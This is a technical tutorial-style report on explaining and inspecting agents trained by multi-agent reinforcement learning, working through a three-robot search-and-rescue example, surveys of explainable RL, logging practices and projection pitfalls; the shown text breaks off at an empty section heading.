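# How to inspect the policies and beliefs of agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning

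## What a team of learned agents is, and what there is to inspect

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by reward in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a car or a video game character. Its rule for choosing actions comes from training rather than from engineers, and is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. A team can therefore coordinate well even though its developers cannot say why one member waited and another went ahead. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that tries to make such behaviour understandable to people. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) point out in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most XRL methods come from work on single agents.

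### Learning from reward

Start with one robot on a grid. At every time step the environment is in some *state*, meaning the complete situation: where the robot stands, where the walls are, what lies behind them. The robot takes an *action*, the state changes, and the training algorithm receives a number, the *reward*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the record of its observations, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. Training aims at a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

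$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 12 that is three steps away counts for about 8.7 now.

An agent's sensors give it an *observation*, which rarely includes the whole state. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Writers often blur state and observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), for example, uses one letter for both. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) reserves "state" for the true underlying situation. That distinction is worth keeping when inspecting a team, because one network may receive the state during training while the network that acts never does.

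A single observation can leave out a great deal, so a good policy usually uses the history of what the agent has observed and done. Many networks keep a running summary of that history in their activations. An agent can therefore act differently on two identical camera views, and its behaviour will seem arbitrary to an inspector who compares only the views.

A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a situation if the agent keeps to a given policy. Written $V(h)$, it rates the history $h$; written $Q(h,a)$, it rates taking action $a$ at that history. Some methods learn $Q$ and simply take the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods train two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates value and serves to train the actor. In a simple version, training computes after each step

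$$\delta = r + \gamma V(h') - V(h),$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later. Suppose the critic gives 8 for the present history and 10 for the next one, no reward arrives, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $\delta = 0 + 9 - 8 = 1$. Things went better than the critic's estimate, and the update makes the action just taken more probable. The reward influences the actor only through a very large number of small corrections of this kind.

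### Three robots and a pile of rubble

Amato models a team that shares one reward as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Its parts are familiar from the single robot. Each agent has its own set of actions and receives its own observations, but the next state, the observations and the reward depend on all the agents' actions. A solution is a joint policy, a set of local policies with one for each agent.

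The running example in this report is a team of three robots searching a collapsed building, drawn as a grid. Each robot has six actions, since it can step in four directions, wait, or use its tool. Robots 1 and 2 have lifting arms. If they lift opposite ends of a pile of rubble in the same time step, they clear it and the team receives a reward of 12. Lifting alone has no effect. Once the pile is cleared, robot 3 can treat the victim behind it, for a team reward of 6. There are no other rewards, so a complete rescue earns 18 before discounting. Each robot observes only nearby cells, so robot 1 cannot see from its end of the pile whether robot 2 has reached the other end, and robot 3, around the corner, cannot see whether the pile has been cleared.

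Researchers test explanation methods on problems much like this. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses a search-and-rescue domain with one flying robot and two ground robots. Only the two ground robots working together can remove an obstacle, and a robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), an engineer clears rubble and a medic saves victims who may be hidden under it.

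### Who has which information, and when

Amato sorts MARL methods by how much information the training algorithm has and how much the agents have afterwards.

| Arrangement | What training uses | What chooses robot 3's action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Central throughout | Histories and actions of all robots | One controller with input from all three robots |
| Central training, decentralised execution | The same, and perhaps the true state | Robot 3's own network, with robot 3's history alone |
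| Decentralised throughout | Robot 3's own history, plus the team reward | Robot 3's own network, with robot 3's history alone |

Under central control, the team is formally a single agent that chooses among all combinations of the robots' actions. If each robot has six actions, three robots have $6^3 = 216$ combinations and ten have more than 60 million. In decentralised training, each robot learns as if the others were part of its environment. The most common arrangement, according to Amato, combines centralised training with decentralised execution, because a simulator can supply information during training that no robot will have in the field.

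In the usual actor-critic form of this middle arrangement, one central critic takes in the histories of all three robots, and each robot has an actor that takes in only its own. After training, the developers can discard the critic, and the actors choose actions without it. Suppose robot 3 sets off towards the pile just as robot 2 arrives there, and the critic's estimate jumps at the same moment. The critic received robot 2's arrival as an input, but robot 3's actor had no access to it, so the arrival can't be why robot 3 set off. The jump is evidence about the team's prospects and about how training would have corrected the actor, but it doesn't show why robot 3 moved.

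Published work sometimes relies on the critic in this way. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots to fill a target shape and then mapped the critic's values across the space. The values were high in the empty centre, and the peak moved to the boundary as the centre filled. They describe this as drawing the robots inward and then outward. That is plausible, because their training method adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates higher. But their check for this task compares critic values inside and outside the shape, and the critic doesn't choose the robots' actions. The evidence is stronger in their second task, with predators and prey, because that map shows the actor's own output.

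Some teams have no actor. In value decomposition networks (VDN), each robot has a local $Q$-network and takes the action to which that network gives the highest number. Training adjusts the local networks so that the sum of their outputs approximates the value of the joint action. QMIX, a successor, replaces the sum with a more flexible combination in which a higher local number never lowers the joint one. In both methods, an inspector must study the local networks. Amato notes that their numbers are utilities and do not estimate any particular return. In the rubble example, subtracting 10 from all of robot 1's numbers and adding 10 to all of robot 2's would change neither the sum nor any robot's choice, so higher numbers for robot 2 are no basis for concluding that its expected return is higher than robot 1's.

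Tracing the actual inputs of whatever chooses the actions is worthwhile before explaining anything, because a method's label is not enough to tell which case applies. Writers often describe the Multi-Agent Transformer as central training with decentralised execution, but Amato points out that each agent's action depends on the other agents' observations and on actions they have already chosen, which requires central execution. Many teams also share one set of weights, so "robot 1's network" and "robot 2's network" are the same network with different inputs.

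### What there is to inspect

Recorded behaviour is the most accessible material, because anyone who can run the team can collect it, even without access to the networks. A trajectory shows what robot 3 observed and did, and many episodes together show what it tends to do. In decentralised teams, an inspector has to piece the records together. In the setting that Boggess and colleagues studied in 2025, there is no global clock, and each agent's record holds only its own contribution and reward. Even complete logs from robots 1 and 3 may not show which of two events came first.

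With access to the networks, an inspector can also read their outputs. These distinguish an actor that gives "wait" a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99, though the two may look alike in a short recording. The inspector can also get outputs for situations that never occurred. Mi and colleagues placed a virtual agent, invisible to the real ones, at many points in the space, fed the trained network what the agent would observe at each point, and coloured a map by the network's response.

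Besides a network's outputs, one can inspect its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In a network with memory, these may carry information about things the robot can no longer observe, which is why one looks for beliefs in them.

In some teams, the agents exchange messages. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate messages in natural language, which a person can at least read, from codes that the agents develop in training. They expect that analyzing the codes might amount to finding patterns and matching similar messages. They add that intervening on the messages could help show how agents interpret them.

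Finally, you can inspect the training history, which includes saved copies of the networks, the rewards over time, and the order in which skills appeared. Developers who keep only the final weights lose this material permanently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracts logical rules from policies and applies metrics to those rules to follow training, for both single agents and teams.

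### Three meanings of "reason"

Someone who asks why robot 3 waited by the corner may be asking any of three questions, and much confusion in this field comes from answering one of them with evidence about another.

One explanation is the **reward** that shaped the policy. On this reading, robot 3 waits because policies that waited earned the 6 more often. This is true of how the policy developed but explains little about how it works now. As Amato observes, agents do not condition their policies on rewards and can keep operating without them, so the 6 plays no part in robot 3's choice at the corner. Nor can a reader foresee from the reward what behaviour will develop. In Mi and colleagues' experiment, prey lost a point on each collision with a predator and received small penalties for moving and turning. The reward had no term for grouping, but the prey still formed herds, aligned in direction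 and moving closer together when predators were present.

The reward can even mislead an inspector about an agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new surroundings but pursue something other than what their training rewarded. This can happen when two features always occur together in training. If every victim in training lay by the east wall, robot 3 would earn the same reward whether it learned to head for victims or to head east, and its behaviour would show which it had learned only when a victim lay elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports such failures in grid worlds even under domain randomisation, a standard practice of varying the training environments.

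Another meaning is the **mechanism**, the information and computation that produced this action. It includes which inputs mattered, what the network carried over from earlier steps, and what would have changed the output. Most inspectors want to know this, or should. Recorded behaviour can suggest an answer, but different mechanisms can produce the same record.

An **account** is a description that a person can understand, such as "robot 3 waits until the others have cleared the way". People need accounts because nobody can follow a list of ten thousand weights. An account is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what produced the behaviour, and an account that is easy to understand may not be faithful. The sentence about robot 3 would sound just as plausible if the robot simply waited for eight steps in every episode. Poupart and colleagues warn of "interpretability illusions" and note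 that there are no ground-truth explanations to compare with.

Explanations of a policy differ in scope and in origin, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the common terms. A *local* explanation concerns one choice of action, such as robot 3's waiting at step nine, and a *global* one describes the whole policy. A *built-in* (or intrinsic) explanation comes with a policy that people can read directly, such as a set of rules. A *post hoc* explanation comes after training, for a policy that nobody built to be readable. A post hoc explanation always differs from the policy to some degree, and someone has to check by how much. A built-in explanation avoids this problem, but a readable policy may perform worse or, as Poupart and colleagues argue, may not scale to a team.

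### What a team makes harder

Robots 1 and 2 earn the reward of 12 only by lifting together, so it is not obvious which of them earned it, and robot 3's reward of 6 depends on all three. Shared success can also depend on a convention. Suppose there were two identical piles. Each robot might rate both equally, as in a case that Amato constructs, yet the team succeeds only if both go to the same one. Neither robot's values would explain why they chose that pile.

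The partners also change during training. When robot 1 learns independently, its value for lifting is an average over whatever robot 2 was doing. If robot 2 is in place a quarter of the time early in training, lifting brings 3 on average. If it is later in place three quarters of the time, the same action at the same observation brings 9. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. Robot 1's policy therefore reflects successive versions of robot 2, most of which no longer exist, and replacing robot 2 can make a sound explanation of robot 1 obsolete.

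Hidden information mostly makes the mechanism harder to find. An inspector who sees the whole map can easily assume that robot 3 knows things only the inspector knows. The inspector can also underestimate what robot 3 knows. Robot 3 cannot see the pile, but it may have met robot 1 coming away from it, and its network may still carry a trace of that meeting many steps later. An explanation based only on robot 3's current observation would miss the cause, which began with robot 1's decision.

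The number of possible combinations quickly makes a team's behaviour hard to describe intelligibly. By a formula Amato gives, a robot that acts for three steps, with only two possible observations and two actions, has 128 possible deterministic policies, and a team of three has about 2.1 million. One more step brings the team to 35 trillion. An inspector has only one learned joint policy to explain, but must still describe what it does across joint situations. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues reduced a three-robot problem to six yes-or-no features per robot, such as whether it has detected the victim, which allows 262,144 combinations across the team. In sampled runs, the trained team reached 63 of these, with 577 transitions between them. Boggess and colleagues judged even a map of that size too complex for people to understand, and it does not show how the robots would act in combinations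 that the runs did not reach.

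## Choosing a question and a method with the surveys of explainable reinforcement learning

An inspector who wants to know why robot 3 waits at the corner can choose from more than two hundred published methods, most of them built for a single agent. Survey articles group these methods differently, so one method can appear under "feature importance" in one survey and under "policy" in another. Surveys are still the quickest way to find a method for someone who already has a precise question.

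### Making the question precise

Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain, which can be a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. The question "Why does robot 3 wait?" could be about any of these. An inspector may want to know why it waited at step nine of one episode, which choices in a failed episode made the team fail the rescue, or whether it always waits until the others have cleared the pile. A heat map of robot 3's input at step nine doesn't show how the robot generally behaves, and a summary of its behavior may leave out the step that went wrong.

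When asking about a single action, it helps to name the alternative, as in "Why did robot 3 wait rather than step forward?" Saulières divides the methods for explaining actions into two groups by the kind of answer they give. *Feature importance* methods look for the parts of the input that led to the choice. One variety constructs a counterfactual state, a slightly changed input for which the agent would have stepped forward. *Expected outcome* methods describe the outcomes the agent could expect from each action.

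The material an inspector has narrows the choice further. *Model-agnostic* methods treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour, while *model-specific* methods need a particular kind of network. An inspector who has only recordings can rule out most methods that need internal activations without reading the papers about them.

### Where five surveys put the same decision tree

Suppose an inspector records what robot 3 observes and does over many episodes, then trains a decision tree to predict its actions. A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in an action. The first test might be whether robot 3 has met robot 1 coming from the pile, and if it has, the tree predicts that robot 3 will step forward. The tree is a *surrogate model*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. A good way to compare five surveys is to look up this method in each.

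Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, call Puiutta and Veith's 2020 survey the first published survey of the field. Puiutta and Veith took their two distinctions, scope and timing, from research on explaining classifiers. The tree is global in scope and post hoc in timing, but the same labels would fit an imitation of an image classifier. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such divisions ignore the parts specific to reinforcement learning, such as the reward.

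Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), whose survey has the same main title as Saulières's, built their classification around the learning agent. Feature importance explanations give the immediate context of an action. Explanations in the "learning process and MDP" category concern the training experiences or the environment. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes an environment by its states, actions, transitions and rewards.) Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour. Milani and colleagues put a tree that covers the whole policy under feature importance rather than at the policy level, because it lets a person check which features led to any given action.

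Qing and colleagues criticise this scheme because its categories overlap. For instance, a policy written as a program counts as feature importance but also explains long-term goals. Their own four categories are based on which part of the learning problem a method explains: the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. The imitating tree fits best under the agent model. They also name decision trees as a typical *intrinsic* architecture, but that describes a tree that controls the robot itself, while Robot 3's tree only imitates the network that controls it.

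*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) starts instead from a psychological theory of how people explain behaviour by its causes. The full framework includes goals, expectations and dispositions. Saulières reports that the paper uses a simplified version for existing methods, with two categories: how perception affects the agent's actions and outcomes, and how the agent chooses an action and what effects it has. The tree belongs in the perception category because its tests link observed features to actions.

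Dazeley and colleagues also rank explanations by how much intention they attribute to the agent. A zero-order explanation covers only the agent's reaction to an input, a first-order one adds its goal, and a second-order one adds its predictions about what other actors intend. Robot 3's tree is zero-order even if one of its tests mentions robot 1, because the test shows only that meeting robot 1 changes the predicted action, not that robot 3 predicts robot 1's intentions.

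In Saulières's classification, the tree is a policy explanation. He subdivides policy explanations by how they work, and the tree falls under "interpretable policy", then "surrogate model", then "decision tree". He acknowledges that such a tree also explains single actions, but he classifies it by its main product, a readable version of the policy.

The surveys hardly disagree about what the tree is. They sort methods by different properties, so the best one to use depends on which property the inspector already knows. Someone who wants the general rule behind robot 3's behaviour will find surrogate trees quickly through Saulières. Milani and colleagues are more useful for finding which training experiences produced the waiting, because they have a group for methods that identify influential training points. Saulières puts some of that work under policy summaries, where few people would think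 to look. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) instead divides methods into feature, state, dataset and model levels.

### What Saulières counted

Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, is the broadest of these, with more than 250 papers. He took the papers covered by 12 earlier surveys, followed their citations and searched Google Scholar. His selection runs through 2024. His counts follow.

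| What the method explains | How it explains it | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (176) | Interpretable policy | 88 |
| | Human-readable MDP | 49 |
| | Policy summary | 29 |
| | Visual analysis | 10 |
| Sequence (13) | Counterfactual sequence | 6 |
| | Important elements | 4 |
| | Human-readable MDP | 3 |
| Action (90) | Feature importance | 54 |
| | Expected outcomes | 31 |
| | Both of these | 4 |

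These counts are only a rough measure of attention. The action rows add up to 89, and the survey's text gives 34 surrogate models where its table lists 35 by form. More importantly, the three totals add up to 279, while Saulières counts 238 papers directly within XRL. Some papers appear in several places, and others were not mainly about explanation. He says this is true of about 30 of the works on the policy side, which he included because they happen to use readable policies or environments. Without them the policy total would be nearer 146, still well ahead of the other two.

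Of the works on interpretable policies, 54 use policies that are readable from the start and 34 use surrogates, most commonly decision trees (17 works). Work on human-readable MDPs makes part of the environment's description readable without changing the policy, for example by grouping thousands of states into a few that a person can name. Policy summaries select a few informative episodes or states from the agent's behaviour.

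Visual analysis is the least studied way of explaining policies. Saulières's table lists 10 works, which matches the stated total: five interactive toolkits, three visualisations of a network's internal representations and two works that plot simple measures. The count excludes papers classed under another method, such as decision trees, even if they contain many plots. All three visualisations of internal representations concern one type of network playing Atari games. An inspector who wants a ready-made display therefore has few published designs to choose from, even for a single agent.

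The shortage of sequence methods is more serious for teams. A rescue by three robots requires them to arrive, wait and lift in the right order, and it can fail through a combination of choices that each looked sensible at the time. Saulières suspects that the shortage comes from the influence of research on classifiers, which explains either a single decision or the whole model. Geng, Pateria and colleagues similarly argue that most multi-agent methods explain individual decisions but not how agents coordinate over time, and they propose MEASE (Multi-agent Episodic Action Sequence Explanation) to address this.

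Few sequence methods exist. Some identify the steps that mattered most for the result. EDGE, for example, predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that were important for it. Others compare what happened with a counterfactual sequence. In one of these methods, a user proposes a different action, and the agent's own policy continues from there. In the rubble task, an inspector could replace robot 1's wait at step six with a lift and let all three policies continue. Robots 2 and 3 may then act differently too, so the change in reward measures the whole team's response to the replacement and cannot be credited to robot 1 alone.

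Feature importance is the most common way to explain single actions. Of the 54 works that use it, 32 produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice. Saliency maps need an agent whose input is an image. If robot 3's input is a short list of readings from nearby cells, methods that score each feature separately fit better. Saulières found 13 works that do this with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging what each feature adds to the output across many combinations of features. Three use LIME, which perturbs one input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results.

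Expected outcomes can answer a question that no heat map can, namely what the agent stands to gain. Eight of the ten reward-based works in this group use *reward decomposition*. The designers split the reward into named parts before training, and the agent learns a separate value for each part $c$:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

In the rubble task, the parts could be clearing the pile and treating the victim. Suppose robot 1 is at its end of the pile, and its values for lifting are 9 for clearing and 4 for treating, while its values for stepping away are 6 and 3. Lifting has the higher total, 13 to 9, and clearing accounts for three of the four points of difference.

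Milani and colleagues think that explanations of this kind may help laypeople, but that people who want to act on them also need other information, such as the training experiences behind each value. If the team has already been trained, an inspector would have to train new value networks on fresh episodes. Like a critic's values, the values from these networks would not affect the robots' choices.

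### How much of it concerns teams

Very little of this literature concerns more than one agent. Milani and colleagues reviewed 49 of 92 candidate papers and considered only single-agent techniques. None of Qing and colleagues' four categories is about other agents. Dazeley and colleagues do include second-order explanations, which refer to other actors' intentions, but they say that most research on explaining AI stays at the zero-order level.

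Saulières does not classify papers by number of agents, so readers have to identify the multi-agent work from his descriptions and references. Six works are clearly multi-agent, about 2.5 per cent of the 238 papers he counts within XRL. They are one of the 17 surrogate trees, two of the nine surrogate graphs, two works that divide credit among the members of a cooperative team, and one by Boggess and colleagues that checks whether a team's policy can carry out a plan that a user proposes. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a paper can use a multi-agent task without saying so in its title or summary, but it would have to be several times higher for multi-agent work to be more than a small part of XRL.

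A classification designed for one agent can make works on a team question hard to find, as the works on credit show. Saulières lists them among policy summaries, under SHAP, because they use Shapley values. The single-agent works beside them use these values to divide an output among input features, such as speed or position, but in a team the values can divide a result among agents. An inspector who wants to know how much robot 2 contributed to the rescue would be unlikely to look in a section on summarising policies.

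Krajna and colleagues sort methods mainly by how many time steps and actions bear on the current decision. They also label each method as single-agent or multi-agent and note whether the environment and the policy involve chance. The labels make it easy to find multi-agent methods, but the classification dates from 2022, so it doesn't include later ones.

A preprint survey, *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, covers only explainable cooperative MARL, so it excludes competitive settings such as predators and prey. It has four levels: individual behaviour, interaction mechanisms, the emergence of team strategy, and system-level performance. In the rubble task, robot 3's habit of waiting is individual behaviour, and the effect of robot 2's arrival on robot 1's decision to lift is an interaction. The order in which the team clears the pile and then treats the victim is a strategy,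 and the share of successful rescues is system performance. The imitating tree explains robot 3 at the individual level. Adding trees for robots 1 and 2 would describe every individual, but the trees alone would not show how one robot's choice changes another's. For a cooperative team, these levels are a better first filter than any of the single-agent classifications.

In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess (2025) argues that a team needs several types of post hoc explanation. She develops summaries of whole policies and answers to users' queries for both centralised and decentralised teams. For centralised teams, she also develops explanations of how events unfold over time. Poupart and colleagues instead discuss reading a team's trained networks directly, without building a surrogate model.

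### What a survey cannot settle

Inclusion in a survey isn't evidence that a method is faithful. Saulières checked only that each paper proposed or used an XRL method, which is a sensible rule for mapping a field but doesn't test whether the explanations are true. Popularity isn't evidence either, because a surrogate tree can give the wrong reason for robot 3's waiting even though 17 works cover such trees.

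Milani and colleagues warn about this risk. An imitating model learns only from the situations in its examples, so it may go wrong in new ones, and even a good imitation is "still the approximated model, not the original policy". They are more wary of systems that learn to explain actions from human-written explanations, because the results can be plausible without any connection to the agent's decision process and may still increase trust.

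The original papers often don't settle which method to choose either. Of the 238 papers Saulières counts within XRL, only 55 (23 per cent) compare their explanations with those of another XRL method, and the same number include a user study. The four needs he lists for the field are more comparisons, more user studies, better measures of the quality of explanations, and usable interfaces, because even a good method is of little use to someone who can't operate it. He describes an existing proposal for four measures of quality: the performance gap between the original model and its surrogate, the simplicity of the explanation, the number of elements it uses, and its stability.

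Neither those four measures nor a user study directly tests faithfulness, because a simple, stable tree that people understand can still produce the network's actions through a different computation.

An inspector also can't learn from a survey whether a single-agent method will work on a team. SHAP will usually run on robot 3's actor without changes, but it treats a sighting of robot 1 as one more input, like a wall. The resulting explanation may be correct but leave out what robot 1 was doing there. The inspector can check the original paper to see whether the authors tested agents with memory and partial observation, and what they assumed about the other agents when they changed one agent's action.

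Finally, surveys go out of date. Saulières's selection ended almost two years before publication, and much of the work on teams is newer. *MACIE* (2025), for example, assigns shares of a result to individual agents and measures synergy separately. Boggess and colleagues also published their summaries and query answers for decentralised teams after his cut-off. A quick way to find newer work is to look up which recent papers cite a promising older one.

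### From the question to a family of methods

Beliefs are the hardest subject to find in the surveys. Saulières describes a "belief map", but it shows the positions an agent expects to reach after an action, not what it believes about something hidden, such as whether robot 2 has already reached the pile. The closest group in his classification is the visualisation of internal representations, which has three works on Atari games. To inspect beliefs about hidden facts, an inspector has to look beyond the XRL surveys to *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations.

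The table starts from the question. If two rows seem to fit, the question probably still contains two questions.

| Question | Family of methods | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this agent take this action? | Feature importance, counterfactual states, reward decomposition | The network that chose the action, with its real inputs and memory; for reward decomposition, separate values for each part of the reward | The method marks an input that merely accompanies the cause, or misses something the agent remembers |
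| What does this agent do in general? | Surrogate trees, graphs or rules; policy summaries; visual analysis | Many recorded observations and actions, preferably with access to the policy for new situations | The readable version departs from the policy where the records are thin |
| Why did this episode go wrong? | Important steps, counterfactual sequences | The full joint trajectory; for counterfactuals, a simulator that can restart from it | The other agents react to the change, and one agent gets the blame for all of it |
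| What is the team's plan? | Team summaries, answers to "when", "why not" and "what" queries | Joint records of many episodes, with named tasks | The summary suggests a shared intention that no agent has, or omits situations the runs never reached |
| Who contributed to the result? | Shapley values for agents, counterfactual removal or replacement of an agent | Results for the team with members absent or replaced, from a simulator or a model | The shares depend on what replaces the absent agent, and a share of the result is not a reason for acting |
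| What does this agent believe? | Inference from behaviour, probes | Behaviour or activations, matched with the true hidden facts at each step | The information is present in the network, but the policy does not use it |
| What in training led to this behaviour? | Influential training points, analysis of the learning process | Saved training data and copies of the networks | The answer explains how the policy arose and not how it works now |

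## Recording and plotting one agent's behaviour

To learn what robot 3 does in general, an inspector can start with just recordings of it and a way to plot them. *Visual analytics* refers to interactive displays that link several plots, so that selecting something in one changes what appears in the others. With most single-agent tools of this kind, the inspector records many episodes, picks some, plots their steps, returns to the replay when a point looks odd, and then examines the network's output at that step. These tools treat robots 1 and 2 as part of robot 3's environment.

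### What to log

Deshpande and Schneider (2020), in *Vizarel*, start from the record that many training algorithms already keep:

$$e_t = (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}),$$

that is, the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Their system needs only two extra lines in the training program. But a record that is good enough for training leaves out much that an explanation needs. For robot 3, a useful log would hold the following.

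| Record at each step | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Episode, step, random seed, version of the weights | Nobody can replay the moment |
| The observation exactly as the network received it | The inspector explains the action from a picture the robot never had |
| The true state, or an image of it | Events around the corner stay unknown |
| The memory before and after the step | Different actions at identical observations look arbitrary |
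| Probabilities or values for all six actions | A near tie looks like a firm choice |
| Which actions were possible | A forced move looks like a preference |
| The action taken, and whether chance decided it | The inspector looks for a reason where there is none |
| The reward, in parts if it has parts | Nobody can tell what earned it |

People skip the agent's observations surprisingly often. In *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) complain that researchers debug policies with representations that differ from what the agent receives. Their version of Vizarel shows both the researcher's representation and the agent's input. For a swinging pendulum, it plots the three numbers the network receives and displays a picture of the pendulum at the same moment.

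Agents often act at random during training in order to explore, so a recorded action may be due to chance. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) studied an agent learning the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent acted at random 5 per cent of the time, which produced about 1,269 random actions in 25,000 steps. Nothing in the network explains those actions. A trained policy may still sample its actions from its probabilities, so an unlikely action can also be due to chance.

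### Which episodes to look at

A tester chooses the images shown to an image classifier, but *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) points out that a tester controls only an agent's starting situation, and that the policy and the environment determine the rest. If robot 3 never enters the west wing, recording more episodes of the same kind won't show what it would do there.

It helps to keep two sets of episodes. Claims about how often something happens need a random sample. To find trouble, the inspector can pick the episodes with the lowest returns and those with steps at which the choice mattered most. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, rank states by a measure of *criticality*, the gap between the best action's value and the average over all actions:

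$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose robot 3 stands beside the victim. Treating the victim is worth 6, and the other five actions delay the treatment and are worth 5.4 each. The average is 5.5, so $C$ is 0.5. If the robot instead stands next to a hole in the floor, where two actions are safe and worth 5 each and the other four end in a fall and are worth 0, the average is 1.67 and $C$ is 3.33. The measure picks out mistakes that the robot can't undo, but it can give a low rank to the most important act of the rescue. It is also calculated from the network's own values, so a danger that the network hasn't learned gets a low score. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) applies the idea of importance to whole trajectories.

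### Projecting the record onto a plane

If the agent moves in real space, the first plot should be a map. Metz and colleagues note that their tool can use spatial coordinates directly. An inspector will learn more about robot 3 from a grid showing the share of "wait" actions in each cell than from most projections.

A projection becomes useful when each record has dozens of numbers and no natural map, as with a network's memory. The best-known method is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It first turns distances between records into probabilities of being neighbours. For records $x_i$ and $x_j$,

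$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each record, so that every record has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, the *perplexity*. After combining the two directions into one $p_{ij}$ for each pair, the algorithm scatters points $y_i$ on the plane and computes a similar quantity for them:

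$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

It then moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

The formulas show why some features of the plot can mislead. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density, a tight group of records and a loose one can appear equally wide, so **the size of a cluster** doesn't show how varied the behaviour in it was. **The distance between clusters** also means little. Records that are far apart have a $p_{ij}$ of almost zero and add hardly anything to the sum, so the distance between two unrelated clusters is only weakly constrained. **The settings** can create or remove clusters. A low perplexity can split a smooth cloud, or even pure noise, into convincing clumps, and a different random start can rearrange the whole plot.

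Robot 3's observations at consecutive steps, such as nine and ten, closely resemble each other, so each episode tends to appear as a thread in the plot. Two separate threads may therefore represent two strategies or just two episodes of the same strategy.

An inspector can guard against most of these problems by rerunning the projection with several perplexities and random starts, then checking any cluster that persists against the original numbers. Colouring the map helps with this check because it can show what the points in a cluster have in common. In *Graying the Black Box*, Zahavy and colleagues (2016) coloured a t-SNE map of game states by the network's value estimates and by time, and filtered it by features such as the player's position and number of lives.

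Principal component analysis (PCA) flattens the data like a shadow, so records that are far apart can land on top of each other. Metz and colleagues generally got better results from UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, than from PCA or t-SNE, because it balanced local and overall structure. But UMAP requires the same caution about distances and settings as t-SNE. Metz and colleagues also put the records of all agents and training stages into one joint projection, which matters because positions in separately computed maps aren't comparable. Empty areas in any of these maps show only that the recordings contain nothing there.

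### From the overview to a single step

Vizarel plots each stored experience as a point on a projected map. Points are larger where the critic's error $\delta$, the difference between what it predicted and what followed, has a larger absolute value. The user can draw a loop around a group of points to see the distribution of actions in it, or select a point to plot the error over its whole trajectory. Hovering over a step shows the matching image. In a simulated running task, Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider found that the errors varied widely and took this as a sign that the critic was overestimating values. Large points are good places to look for training problems but a poorer guide to odd behaviour, because the critic's error may concern something the actor never used.

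VISITOR links a projected map to a curve of rewards over time, and both to a detailed view of one step with its action probabilities. Metz and colleagues tried it with eight experts on three Atari games. The experts found the reward curve the most convenient starting point. They used the map less than intended, found it hard to interpret, and sometimes felt overwhelmed by it. Metz and colleagues then added a simpler view that merges similar trajectories and highlights where they split, which one expert called a favourite.

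The experts were more likely to notice behaviour that was easy to see. All eight identified major events such as the ball breaking through the wall in Breakout. Six noticed that the paddle narrowly missed balls it should have reached, and six saw that always taking the most probable action would prevent some of those misses. In Seaquest, a submarine game, four of five discovered that the agent had learned to surface for oxygen, but only two noticed that it first had to collect divers. This precondition mattered more for the agent's failure than anything that was easy to see. Similar preconditions in the rubble task, such as robot 1 having left the pile, would be just as easy to miss.

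### Searching for habits

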